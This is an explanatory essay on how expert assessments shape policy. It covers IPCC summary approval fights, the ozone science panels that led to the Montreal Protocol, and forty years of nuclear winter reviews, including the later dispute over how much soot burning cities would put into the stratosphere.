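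The official record may not show who objected. At the Bangkok meeting, Germany, Belgium and France complained that the draft records of three earlier sessions did not identify the speakers. Saudi Arabia opposed even counting how many countries had supported each position, and India argued that the numbers do not matter under consensus. Governments could not agree, so they put off approving all three records. For now, outsiders have to rely largely on the *Bulletin* to learn which country opposed what.

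### Madrid, 1995: "discernible"

The best-known sentence produced by an approval session dates from November 1995, when delegates from 96 countries met 28 lead authors in Madrid to approve the summary of the physical science volume of the IPCC's second assessment. Chapter 8 of that volume covered whether scientists could detect a human effect on the climate amid its natural variation. Benjamin Santer, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the team that wrote it.

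Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both heavily dependent on oil exports, argued that the evidence was too preliminary for a firm conclusion. Delegates rejected "appreciable", the authors' word for the human influence, and considered many alternatives before Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chairman, suggested "discernible". The approved sentence read: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

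"Discernible" was weaker than the word it replaced, because an influence can be discernible without being large. But the oil-exporting countries, which had resisted the sentence for much of the session, did not block it.

The bigger dispute was over changes Santer made to chapter 8 after the session, in response to comments from governments and other reviewers. He cut a closing summary because the other chapters had only an opening one, and he deleted or rewrote several cautious passages. The deletions included a statement that no study had yet positively attributed any of the observed climate change to human causes.

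The volume appeared in June 1996. Within days Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, attacked it in the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that opposed limits on emissions. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, had already accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing".

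Santer and his co-authors replied that they had made the changes in response to review, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. They pointed out that the draft before Madrid had already concluded that the results, taken together, pointed towards a human influence. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider later studied the episode and found that Santer had followed the rules, although the rules were unclear about when a chapter became final. Schneider was not a neutral judge, because he had been in Madrid as an IPCC author.

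The charge of corruption was unfounded, and later assessments reached the chapter's conclusion with much stronger evidence. But Seitz had identified a real weakness. IPCC officials told *Nature* that the revisions were mainly meant to make the chapter consistent with the summary, and the journal's editors thought that removing some of the caveats had subtly changed the chapter's tone. Readers in 1996 had no official list of what Santer had changed or why. The written list that the IPCC now requires would have dispelled much of the suspicion immediately.

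The outcome was the opposite in another volume of the same assessment. One chapter valued lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, so a death in a rich country counted for more than one in a poor country. India and other governments were outraged. According to Tol, who co-wrote the chapter, the IPCC's leaders sided with the governments, and the chapter was disowned in the summary.

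### Berlin, 2014: the missing figures

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. Graphs in the draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed that emissions had grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China.

Several developing countries objected to graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income. The 1992 climate treaty had divided the world into developed countries, which had to act first, and everyone else. Governments were then negotiating the 2015 Paris agreement, and whether to keep that division was one of their hardest questions. The graphs could be read as an answer to it. Delegates could not agree on another way to group the countries, so they removed the graphs and the accompanying text from the summary. Both remained in the volume's technical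 summary and chapters, which governments accept without approving each line.

Several of the volume's authors disagreed in *Science* that July. David Victor and two colleagues thought that governments had removed information policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash and two others replied that the choice of categories was never neutral. Sorting countries by present income draws attention to recent growth, while a graph of emissions since 1850 would draw attention to Europe and the United States. Dubash's group had a point about the graphs, but it supports printing both more than it supports leaving them out.

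The section on international cooperation fared even worse. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who co-led the chapter it was based on, described the session in an open letter to the IPCC's leaders. In a contact group that lasted about two hours, governments agreed only after deleting almost 75% of the text. They removed some sentences because one or two countries disliked them. Stavins did not blame the delegates, who were protecting their countries' positions in the climate talks, but he thought the result should be called a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

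Tol says governments removed material that included a clear account of research on why countries struggle to agree on binding emission targets. That December, a few months later, negotiators in Lima moved to voluntary national pledges instead.

### What governments usually change

The Madrid and Berlin sessions are famous because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In a more systematic study, published in *Science Advances* in 2016, Katharine Mach and three colleagues compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions. They found that the text usually grew, by 17 to 53% in recent assessment reports. It shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not reach consensus, as in Berlin.

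The team also followed one summary through every stage. Most of the changes came before the session, as the authors responded to written comments. These changes mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, delegates asked for more examples, more attention to policy and more nuance in the expert judgements.

These findings count against the idea that governments routinely remove the substance of the summaries. But length is a crude measure, since a summary can grow while its most important sentence gets weaker. Comparing drafts also can't detect what authors leave out at the start because they expect governments to object. Two of Mach's co-authors, Christopher Field and Michael Mastrandrea, had helped to run the working group on impacts, and Mach had worked for it too.

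Approval is most useful as evidence when a finding goes against the interests of a government that takes part in the approval. Saudi Arabia had strong reasons to remove the "discernible" sentence and many chances to do so. Its failure suggests that the authors could defend the sentence against determined critics, although diplomatic pressure from other countries may have helped. A reader can learn very little from an omission alone, because a finding may have been removed for lack of evidence or because one delegation disliked it. The reader can often find out which by comparing the approved summary with the published draft that governments received.

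### Whether governments stand by what they approve

Defenders of approval usually argue that governments cannot later disown findings they have agreed to. *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, attributes the IPCC's influence partly to consensus, which commits governments to the science. Michael Oppenheimer told E&E News that the IPCC had won the trust of all governments and so let them negotiate "on the basis of the science".

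Governments have sometimes approved a scientific summary and then resisted its use in negotiations. In July 1996 ministers at the UN climate talks cited the IPCC's Madrid sentence on human influence on the climate in a declaration that called for binding limits on emissions. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected to the declaration, although they had let the sentence through eight months earlier. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of an IPCC special report on 1.5°C of warming, but the United States announced that its acceptance did not mean it endorsed the findings. At the climate talks in Katowice two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report.

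Governments can disown an approved summary, and some have. Approval makes this more embarrassing, because other countries can point out that the objector was present when the summary was approved. It probably matters more to the many governments that do not strongly dispute the findings, since they can start negotiating without first arguing about the science. Nobody can measure this benefit, because there is no version of the IPCC without government approval to compare it with.

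Tol would keep governments involved but give control of the IPCC to their research and higher education authorities, which have no climate policy to defend. A less drastic reform would keep the present delegates. If the authors supported a finding but governments could not agree on it, the summary would include the finding and name the countries that objected. The IPCC's principles already allow something close to this.

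### The seventh assessment

Governments are still arguing over when to publish the three main volumes of the seventh assessment. In Addis Ababa in October 2026 they narrowed the timetable to four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
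| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three volumes before the UN's review of climate action finishes in late 2028. But Bomzan notes that the technical phase of the review ends in June 2028, when only the physical science volume would be out under any option. Supporters of a slower schedule say the faster ones would leave less than three years for the work and politicise the science by tying it to the review.

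The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told Carbon Brief in April that publication by the end of 2028 would be possible only if governments decided before the end of 2026. In December, governments deferred the decision again. If Skea was right, the countries that wanted later reports have got their way by withholding their agreement until time ran out.

The dispute also nearly stopped the IPCC's other work. Some governments opposed budgets that they thought favoured a particular timetable, and without an approved budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend the money it already has. Skea told the December meeting that the partial budget for 2027 was a "severe compromise".

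Attendance at these meetings is also a problem. Only 106 of the 195 member countries were represented in Bangkok. More than 30 African governments warned that poor internet and unreliable electricity would make it hard to join the online December meeting. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take part. Consensus in the IPCC means nobody present objected, so an outsider should check who attended before describing a summary as the view of 195 governments.

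### The United States leaves the room

In February 2025 Reuters reported that the Trump administration had ordered federal scientists to stop work on the IPCC's assessments. The United States sent no delegation to that month's IPCC session in Hangzhou, the first it had missed since the panel began in 1988, or to the October session in Lima. NASA also ended its contract for the staff who supported the working group on cutting emissions. It abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Katherine Calvin, who co-chairs that group.

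On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC. The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving. It replied the next day that participation was voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement".

The most immediate loss is funding. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC, or about $67 million, according to Carbon Brief. In 2024 it gave around $1.8 million, while Germany, the next-largest donor, gave $383,000. The United States gave nothing in 2025. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut its funding in 2017, but contributions were already falling when the IPCC met in Lima.

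The effect on approval is harder to judge. The summaries that the United States approved between 2021 and 2023 still stand, including the statement that humans have unequivocally warmed the planet. The remaining governments can approve new summaries without the United States, and those with the most to lose from strong findings, such as Saudi Arabia, can still challenge the wording. For everyone outside the United States, an approved sentence will be about as good a guide to the evidence as before.

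Approval will do less to bring governments together without the United States. The country has the largest historical emissions, and it will be able to say that it never agreed to the summaries, much as it kept its name off the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University and an author of the IPCC's sixth assessment, told E&E News that the administration was not going to negotiate over the climate anyway, "so maybe it doesn't matter much" in the near term. It could matter more to a later president who wants to rejoin the talks, because the United States will have had no part in approving the science behind them.

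The first summary due for approval in this cycle is for a special report on cities, which the IPCC scheduled for March 2027. The United States remains eligible to take part, so it could skip the drafting and still send a delegation to contest the wording.

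## Ozone depletion: from disputed hypothesis to accepted warning

Every country has joined the treaty that relies on ozone assessments, even though governments have never negotiated the wording of those assessments line by line. The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, and for most of that time several scientific bodies assessed the danger separately and reached different conclusions.

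### The 1974 hypothesis and the rival assessments

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

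- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged and can repeat the cycle thousands of times. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Rowland and Molina expected this to reduce stratospheric ozone by 7 to 13% over the next hundred years.

Nobody had observed such a loss. Chemists could test each reaction in a laboratory, but the total depended on dozens of reaction rates and on computer models that were still crude. The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on releasing CFCs at about the same rate:

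| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the reaction rates. By 1984 the Academy was also considering other gases, such as methane and carbon dioxide, which partly offset the effect of chlorine. *Reason* reported that the Academy thought total ozone might increase because of these gases.

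Revising an estimate after a better measurement is good science, but the revisions looked bad to anyone who had to act on the number. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), the Academy's 1982 report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost. If cases rise in proportion, lowering the predicted ozone loss from 16.5% to about 3% removed at least 160,000 cases from the forecast. Opponents of regulation remembered the swings for years, and in 1992 Reason still complained that the predictions had "fluctuated wildly". All four reports predicted that CFCs by themselves would destroy ozone, but their estimates of how much differed.

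US policy did not follow the Academy's estimates of ozone loss. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the estimate was 7.5%, but imposed no comparable restriction after the estimate more than doubled.

A government that disliked the Academy's answer could also turn to a different assessment. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that a British government study had concluded that scientists understood ozone loss too poorly for such estimates to mean much. A committee of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had both countries' new reports when it met in Paris in November 1979. The National Research Council notes that the American and British assessments each used scientists from their own country. Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI, and the United States had already banned most CFC sprays, so an outsider could easily suspect that each report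 served the interests of the country that paid for it.

### One international assessment in 1985

Robert Watson of NASA coordinated an assessment, dated 1985, that brought the separate efforts together. Hundreds of scientists from many countries took part, and its sponsors included UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), three US agencies and European government bodies. Because so many of the leading researchers were involved, no government could easily assemble an equally qualified panel to contradict it.

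The three-volume report was written for other scientists rather than to persuade ministers, and it had no executive summary. Its models projected an eventual ozone loss of roughly 5 to 9% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. This was well within the range of the Academy's earlier figures, so it cannot explain why governments took this report more seriously. The report also projected losses under many different assumptions about future emissions, and found that they would be much larger if emissions kept growing. Readers could now see that unlimited growth was dangerous, even if some reaction rates were still unsettled.

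The National Research Council calls the assessment essential to ending ten years of deadlock. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol and committed to halve the production and consumption of CFCs and freeze those of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

### What the Antarctic ozone hole contributed

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, rather than the assessment, may explain why the warning was accepted. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted such a loss, because the models covered only reactions between gases. The ozone hole depends on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which form in the extreme cold of the polar winter.

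When governments signed the Protocol, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or changes in the winds had caused the hole. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive measurements over Antarctica that month, and NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. The treaty's scientific case therefore rested on the projections of gradual loss worldwide. The hole alarmed the public and ministers, and probably made them less patient with the remaining uncertainties. Nobody can say how much less, because the discovery and the assessment came within a year of each other.

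The ozone hole also embarrassed the assessors, who had been right that chlorine was dangerous but had missed where it would do the most damage. Their models agreed fairly well with one another but all left out the same chemistry, much as ice-sheet models all left out the same processes twenty years later.

### How the Ozone Trends Panel checked the records

A second report in 1985 claimed that ozone was falling fast over the whole planet. Its data, from two instruments on the Nimbus-7 satellite, seemed to show total ozone declining by about 1% a year since 1979, but ground stations showed a smaller decline. In October 1986 NASA and four other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel, again under Watson, to find out which record was right.

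Most assessments review published papers. The panel, which involved more than 100 scientists, also did new research by reanalysing nearly all the original measurements.

The error in the satellite record came from a part called the diffuser plate. Each satellite instrument compared sunlight scattered back by the atmosphere with direct sunlight reflected off the plate, which slowly degraded in space. Nobody could work out the rate of degradation from the satellite data alone, and the people who found the 1% decline had assumed the wrong rate. The panel compared the satellite readings with ground readings taken at nearly the same time and place, and adjusted the satellite record to match the ground readings.

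It also corrected the ground record for two natural cycles that change ozone levels: the roughly eleven-year cycle of solar activity, and a reversal of the winds high above the equator about every two years. The main results were:

| Total ozone | Period | Earlier claim or model prediction | Panel's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the world, from satellites | 1978–85 | Loss of about 1% a year | Loss of 2–3% in all |
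| Northern middle latitudes in winter, from the ground | 1969–86 | Loss of 0.8–2.0% | Loss of 2.3–6.2% |
| Antarctica in spring | Decade to 1987 | None predicted | Loss of more than 50% |

The panel rejected the most alarming claim about global ozone and attributed part of the remaining satellite trend to the weakening sun. But it found that winter losses over North America, Europe and northern Asia were real and, on average, larger than models had predicted. These findings made it difficult to accuse the panel of accepting any evidence that pointed to disaster.

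Once the satellite data had been adjusted to match the ground stations, the two records were no longer independent, so the panel needed other checks. One was temperature, because ozone warms the upper stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. The air 45 to 55 kilometres up had cooled by about 1.7°C since 1979, which was consistent with a modest loss of ozone there but not with the large loss in the earlier satellite analysis. The panel also admitted that it could not establish a trend from the ground stations for the tropics or for the southern hemisphere outside Antarctica.

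The assessment separated its stronger conclusions from its weaker ones, though it had no fixed scale of certainty. For Antarctica, it said the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible. It said the losses elsewhere "may be due wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases.

### DuPont changes its position

Three US senators reminded the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, that the company had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. He replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in emissions. The panel released its summary on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

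DuPont could judge the panel's science through one of its own scientists, Mack McFarland, who was a member. He had joined the company in 1983 to help it interpret research on ozone and climate, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2022). Rowland was also a member, so the panel included both a scientist who had helped propose the original hypothesis and an employee of the company with the most to lose from it.

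A company's decision to give up a profitable product because of a scientific report is strong evidence that the report convinced its critics. DuPont also had commercial reasons to do so. The Protocol already required it to halve production, it was developing substitutes, and a full phase-out would create a market for them. But these reasons already applied on 4 March, so the panel's findings are the most likely explanation for the timing.

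### Panels that answer to the treaty

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol made assessment a permanent part of the treaty. Its member countries, known as the parties, convened four panels in late 1988, on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology, and economics. In 1990 they merged the last two into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. In London that year, after receiving the first reports, the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

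The parties set the questions, the panels determine the answers, and the parties then decide how to respond. Under the schedule NOAA published for the 2026 science assessment, outside reviewers were to review the second drafts in late April, and journals had to have accepted every cited paper by 1 June. The scientists met in Geneva in July to settle the executive summary.

At a meeting of the parties in Kigali in November 2026, the science and technology panels reported that the atmosphere contained more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions could account for. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily. They also reorganised some of the technology panel's committees. The parties could have ignored the finding but could not delete it, whereas in an IPCC summary,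 governments could have tried to block a sentence implying that their figures were wrong.

The ozone assessments have gained this standing without the IPCC's calibrated uncertainty language. The National Research Council considers their inconsistent treatment of uncertainty, even within a single panel, an important flaw. The scientists partly avoided this problem by adding up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. They could then draw a curve for each proposed rule showing when the total would fall below a safe level. Ministers could compare the curves without interpreting terms such as "likely". Climate policy has no equally simple measure of success, partly because many more activities produce greenhouse gases.

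### Industry experts on the technology panel

The parties also needed to know how quickly factories could stop using CFCs, and most of the people who knew worked for the companies concerned. Earlier attempts to answer the question had gone badly. In 1979 the Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by no more than 25%, whatever the price. An Academy committee put the limit at 50%. Both had relied heavily on information from industry.

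In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson describes what changed. The panel's organisers set up a separate group for each use of CFCs, such as refrigerants, solvents and foams, and filled it mostly with engineers from companies that bought the chemicals. They excluded the producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them. The groups met in confidence and nobody peer-reviewed their reports. Instead, the organisers relied on members who knew each other's business well but had different interests. A maker of one substitute would face makers of others and the customers who would have to pay for a hasty change, so anyone who exaggerated could expect an expert rival to point it out.

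The panel often reported that industry could make deeper and faster cuts than people had believed, and Parson says these judgements usually proved accurate or slightly too cautious. Within fifteen years the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%. This record is a better test than most assessments ever get, but the panel also influenced the result, because engineers who found a substitute in its meetings went home and used it.

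The arrangement lacked nearly all the signs of credibility that an outsider would normally look for. There were no published comments or independent reviewers, and most members had a financial interest. The groups relied instead on a balance of interests among their members, which an outsider could judge only by looking up who the members were and what each of them sold.

Companies influenced the science panel too. The Scientific Assessment Panel said its 1989 report drew extensively on a study that fifteen CFC producers had organised and paid for. The relevant chapter covered how much damage CFCs and their possible replacements would do to ozone and the climate, so the sponsors had a direct stake in it. The panel disclosed the sponsorship, and more than 50 scientists had taken part in the study.

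### Parson's account of which assessments mattered

Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the standard history of these events, argues that governments seldom acted on new research alone, but did act when an assessment authoritatively answered a question that was holding up a decision. The reports of the 1970s failed because each side had its own experts. The 1985 assessment established that growing emissions would be dangerous, the Trends Panel that ozone losses had already begun, and the technology panel that industry could manage without CFCs.

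The National Research Council found no evidence that the substance of the reports by the panel on the effects of ozone loss ever mattered in the policy debates, even though the panel's subject, which includes skin cancer and crop damage, sounds like the one voters would care about most. By then few governments doubted that losing the ozone layer would be harmful, so a better estimate of the harm did not change their decisions.

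The Council's agreement with Parson is weaker support than it appears, because he sat on the committee that wrote its report, as did McFarland of DuPont. They knew the history unusually well, but they also had reason to think that assessments like the ones they had studied or worked on were important.

A competing explanation is that interests changed, and the assessments gave governments a respectable reason for what they were now willing to do. American industry came to support international controls in 1986, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise regulate alone and leave foreign competitors free. Only a few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. The technology panel fits this account quite well. Parson himself stresses that companies sent their best engineers because the Protocol already required them to halve CFC use. In 1979 they still hoped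 to avoid regulation and had no reason to help.

The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. The 1985 assessment came before the treaty and the change in industry's position, and DuPont reversed itself within days of the Trends Panel's summary. But the technology panel would not have been useful without a binding rule. A government that copied the panel's procedures without the rule might well get another report like those of 1979.

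### The 2026 assessment

The executive summary of the latest edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out at 55 pages, and the full report is due at the end of December. The assessment also examines how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone, which nobody asked the panel about in 1988.

According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the last complete edition, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if current policies stayed in place. The Protocol permits factories to use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, but Reimann et al. (2026) calculate that leaks of these chemicals from the factories could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

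In 2026 the Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather and says it would have been larger still if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 peak. Since 2000, chlorine and bromine levels over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared.

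## Nuclear winter: a warning reassessed over forty years

Expert panels have examined the nuclear winter warning at least four times since 1983, but unlike the ozone warning, it has not led to a treaty. Scientists still disagree about how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, and the size of the danger depends on that amount.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear weapon exploding over a city starts fires across many square kilometres. If there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which air rushes in from all sides and a strong central column carries the smoke upwards. Rain washes most smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Because the soot is black, sunlight heats it and lifts it higher.

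The soot then spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight. Land cools quickly, the oceans more slowly, and less rain falls. Crops could fail in countries that took no part in the war.

Nobody can test the sequence of events leading to nuclear winter as a whole. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) explains that scientists have to study each step separately and combine the results, using theory, models and similar events such as forest fires.

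### How the 1983 findings reached the public

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight, but they did not estimate how much the Earth would cool. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, estimated the cooling the following year. They examined several dozen possible wars. In their main case, with explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, the temperature on land fell to about −20°C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days.

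The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it could not show winds carrying warmth from the oceans to the land. Critics also complained that it ignored feedbacks and poorly represented how rain removes smoke. The TTAPS paper acknowledged large uncertainties.

The findings came out in an unusual order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22–26 April 1983 | Almost 100 scientists examine the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
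| 30 October | Sagan describes them in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers |
| 31 October–1 November | The scientists announce them at a public conference in Washington |
| December | *Science* publishes the paper |

The April meeting was a more demanding review than most papers receive, since a journal normally asks only two or three people for comments. But it was closed, so the public had to rely on the authors' account of how the findings were received. Millions of people also read the conclusion almost two months before other scientists could study the method in print.

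Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, began by accepting that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than others. Sagan added that half a dozen calculations had confirmed the findings and that a National Academy of Sciences panel had reached similar conclusions. The panel released its report a year later, and until then readers could not check the claim. By 1985 the sequence of announcements had many critics, and Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) called the articles and books that followed the *Science* paper "doomful publications".

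### The National Research Council's assessment

The panel Sagan mentioned belonged to the National Research Council. The US Department of Defense had requested and paid for its study in early 1983, before the TTAPS paper appeared. According to the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985), the committee had 18 members, including two retired admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Toon, Turco and Birks were also members.

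The committee chose a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal, and picked values from the middle of the plausible range for each step. It assumed, for instance, that three-quarters of the burnable material in the affected parts of cities would burn and that rain would immediately remove half the smoke. Limited data suggested that 1 to 6% of the burned material would turn into smoke.

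Uncertainties of this kind multiply. The range of 1 to 6% changes the amount of smoke sixfold. If, for illustration, rain might remove either half or 90% of the smoke, the amount remaining would vary by another factor of five. The highest and lowest estimates would then differ by a factor of thirty, before accounting for how high the smoke rises.

Some reviewers of the draft wanted no numbers because they thought the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee published heavily qualified estimates anyway, because readers might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation, and because working through the numbers would show which uncertainties mattered most. A summer war might cool the interiors of northern continents by 10 to 25°C, while a winter war might change temperatures there very little. The committee found a "clear possibility" of severe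 effects across much of the northern temperate zone, unless the true values lay near the mild end of their ranges or the committee had overlooked something that would reduce the cooling.

The Council's 1975 report on the long-term effects of nuclear war had overlooked the importance of smoke from fires. The chairman, Frank Press, called the new report an "interim statement" because more research might well change it.

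Knox (1984), an early reader at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, discussed the report in a memo to colleagues, *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*. He thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about fires "a bit", but he was relieved that the report was as good as it was.

### SCOPE and the first UN study

The scientific unions' international study was the work of their Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE). The study is often called SCOPE-ENUWAR, after its subject, the environmental effects of nuclear war. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, the first of its two volumes, says that its authors avoided both best and worst cases in favour of a "middle ground". Its results are broadly similar to the Council's:

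| | National Research Council | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Size of war | 6,500 megatons | About 6,000 megatons |
| Smoke that rain removes early | 50% from city fires | 30–50% from all fires |
| Summer cooling on land | 10–25°C in the northern temperate zone | 20–40°C under dense smoke within days; autumn or early winter temperatures for weeks |
| Winter war | Perhaps little change | Perhaps no worse than a severe winter in many areas |
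| Harvests | Outside its scope | Covered in the second volume |
| Overall judgement | "Clear possibility" of severe effects | "Strong potential" for large-scale disruption of weather |

SCOPE called its assumption about rain "a major uncertainty in all current assessments". It also estimated that soot high in the atmosphere could cool the whole planet by several degrees for months or years.

The UN General Assembly asked for its own study in resolutions of 1985 and 1986. A group of experts reviewed the existing research for the Secretary-General, and in 1988 they concluded that a major nuclear war would carry a high risk of disrupting the global environment. None of the three assessments defined its terms, so a reader cannot tell whether "high risk" was a stronger judgement than "clear possibility" or the same one in different words.

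Three assessments in four years had agreed that the danger was real, but they were not independent. Toon, Turco and Birks sat on the Council's committee, and the Council thanked Ackerman and Pollack for their contributions, so every TTAPS author except Sagan had helped. SCOPE's first volume had six main authors, including Turco, Ackerman and Crutzen. This overlap was hard to avoid in such a small field. The Council's finding is more persuasive than SCOPE's because people from the armed forces and the weapons laboratories also endorsed it.

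### The 1986 revision

In the summer of 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published "Nuclear Winter Reappraised" in *Foreign Affairs*. Schneider, a climatologist, later helped write the IPCC's first guidance on uncertainty. Their three-dimensional model included winds, the warmth of the oceans and the removal of smoke by rain. In the model, northern land cooled in summer by a little over 10°C on average, about a third as much as in the main TTAPS case. They wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and suggested that "nuclear fall" would be a better name.

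Thompson and Schneider considered even the smaller effect dangerous. A few degrees of cooling in the growing season can ruin a harvest, and they thought hunger might still kill more people than the explosions. But the word "reappraised" in their title and the comparison to autumn were easier to remember than their warning about food.

Sagan and Turco replied in the autumn issue that the new results fell within the range of cases they had published in 1983 and that the danger remained grave. Their point about the range was fair, but the headlines had been about their main case. In 1990 the five TTAPS authors published their own reappraisal, which used three-dimensional models and also found less cooling than in 1983.

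The revised figure was near the bottom of the National Research Council's earlier estimate of 10 to 25°C, which had already drawn on three-dimensional models. The Council's formal assessment had held up much better than the paper that prompted it, although the public was more familiar with the paper.

### The dispute over soot

Research almost stopped after the early 1990s. It resumed in 2007, when Toon, the climatologist Alan Robock and their colleagues studied a hypothetical nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They found that such a war could cool the world's land by 1 to 2°C for several years and reduce rainfall by 10%. In 2014 a related group led by Michael Mills calculated that global cooling would reach 1.6°C after five years.

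A Los Alamos team led by Jon Reisner challenged this in 2018. It studied the same war with the same climate model as Mills, but simulated the fires in detail and found that much less soot reached the stratosphere. It found small effects in the first few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation.

Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that Reisner's fire was not typical of a fire in a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. They disputed how much fuel it had and whether it should have become a firestorm. Since both teams used the same climate model, their disagreement is mostly about fire. Scientists can predict fairly well how a given amount of soot in the stratosphere would affect the climate, but they don't know how much a burning city would put there.

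An outsider might suspect either side of bias, because Toon has defended the theory since 1983 and Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons. But Livermore designs them too. Its scientists studied the question in 2020, including how the amount of fuel affected the height of the smoke. They found a larger effect than Reisner and a shorter one than Mills, which makes it harder to attribute the disagreement to the laboratories' loyalties.

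### The 2025 National Academies report

The US Congress asked for a new study in a law passed for the 2021 financial year. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* came out in June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, paid for it.

None of the 15 committee members was an author of the TTAPS paper or had led either side of the soot dispute. The committee did include Katherine Lundquist, a co-author of the Livermore study, and Nicole Lovenduski, who had studied the effects on the oceans in a project led by Robock and Toon. Another member was Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group in 2007. This was a better balance than in 1985. But outsiders could see less, because only members with security clearance took part in the first phase, which examined classified models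 of the smoke, and the Academies keep the reviewers' comments confidential.

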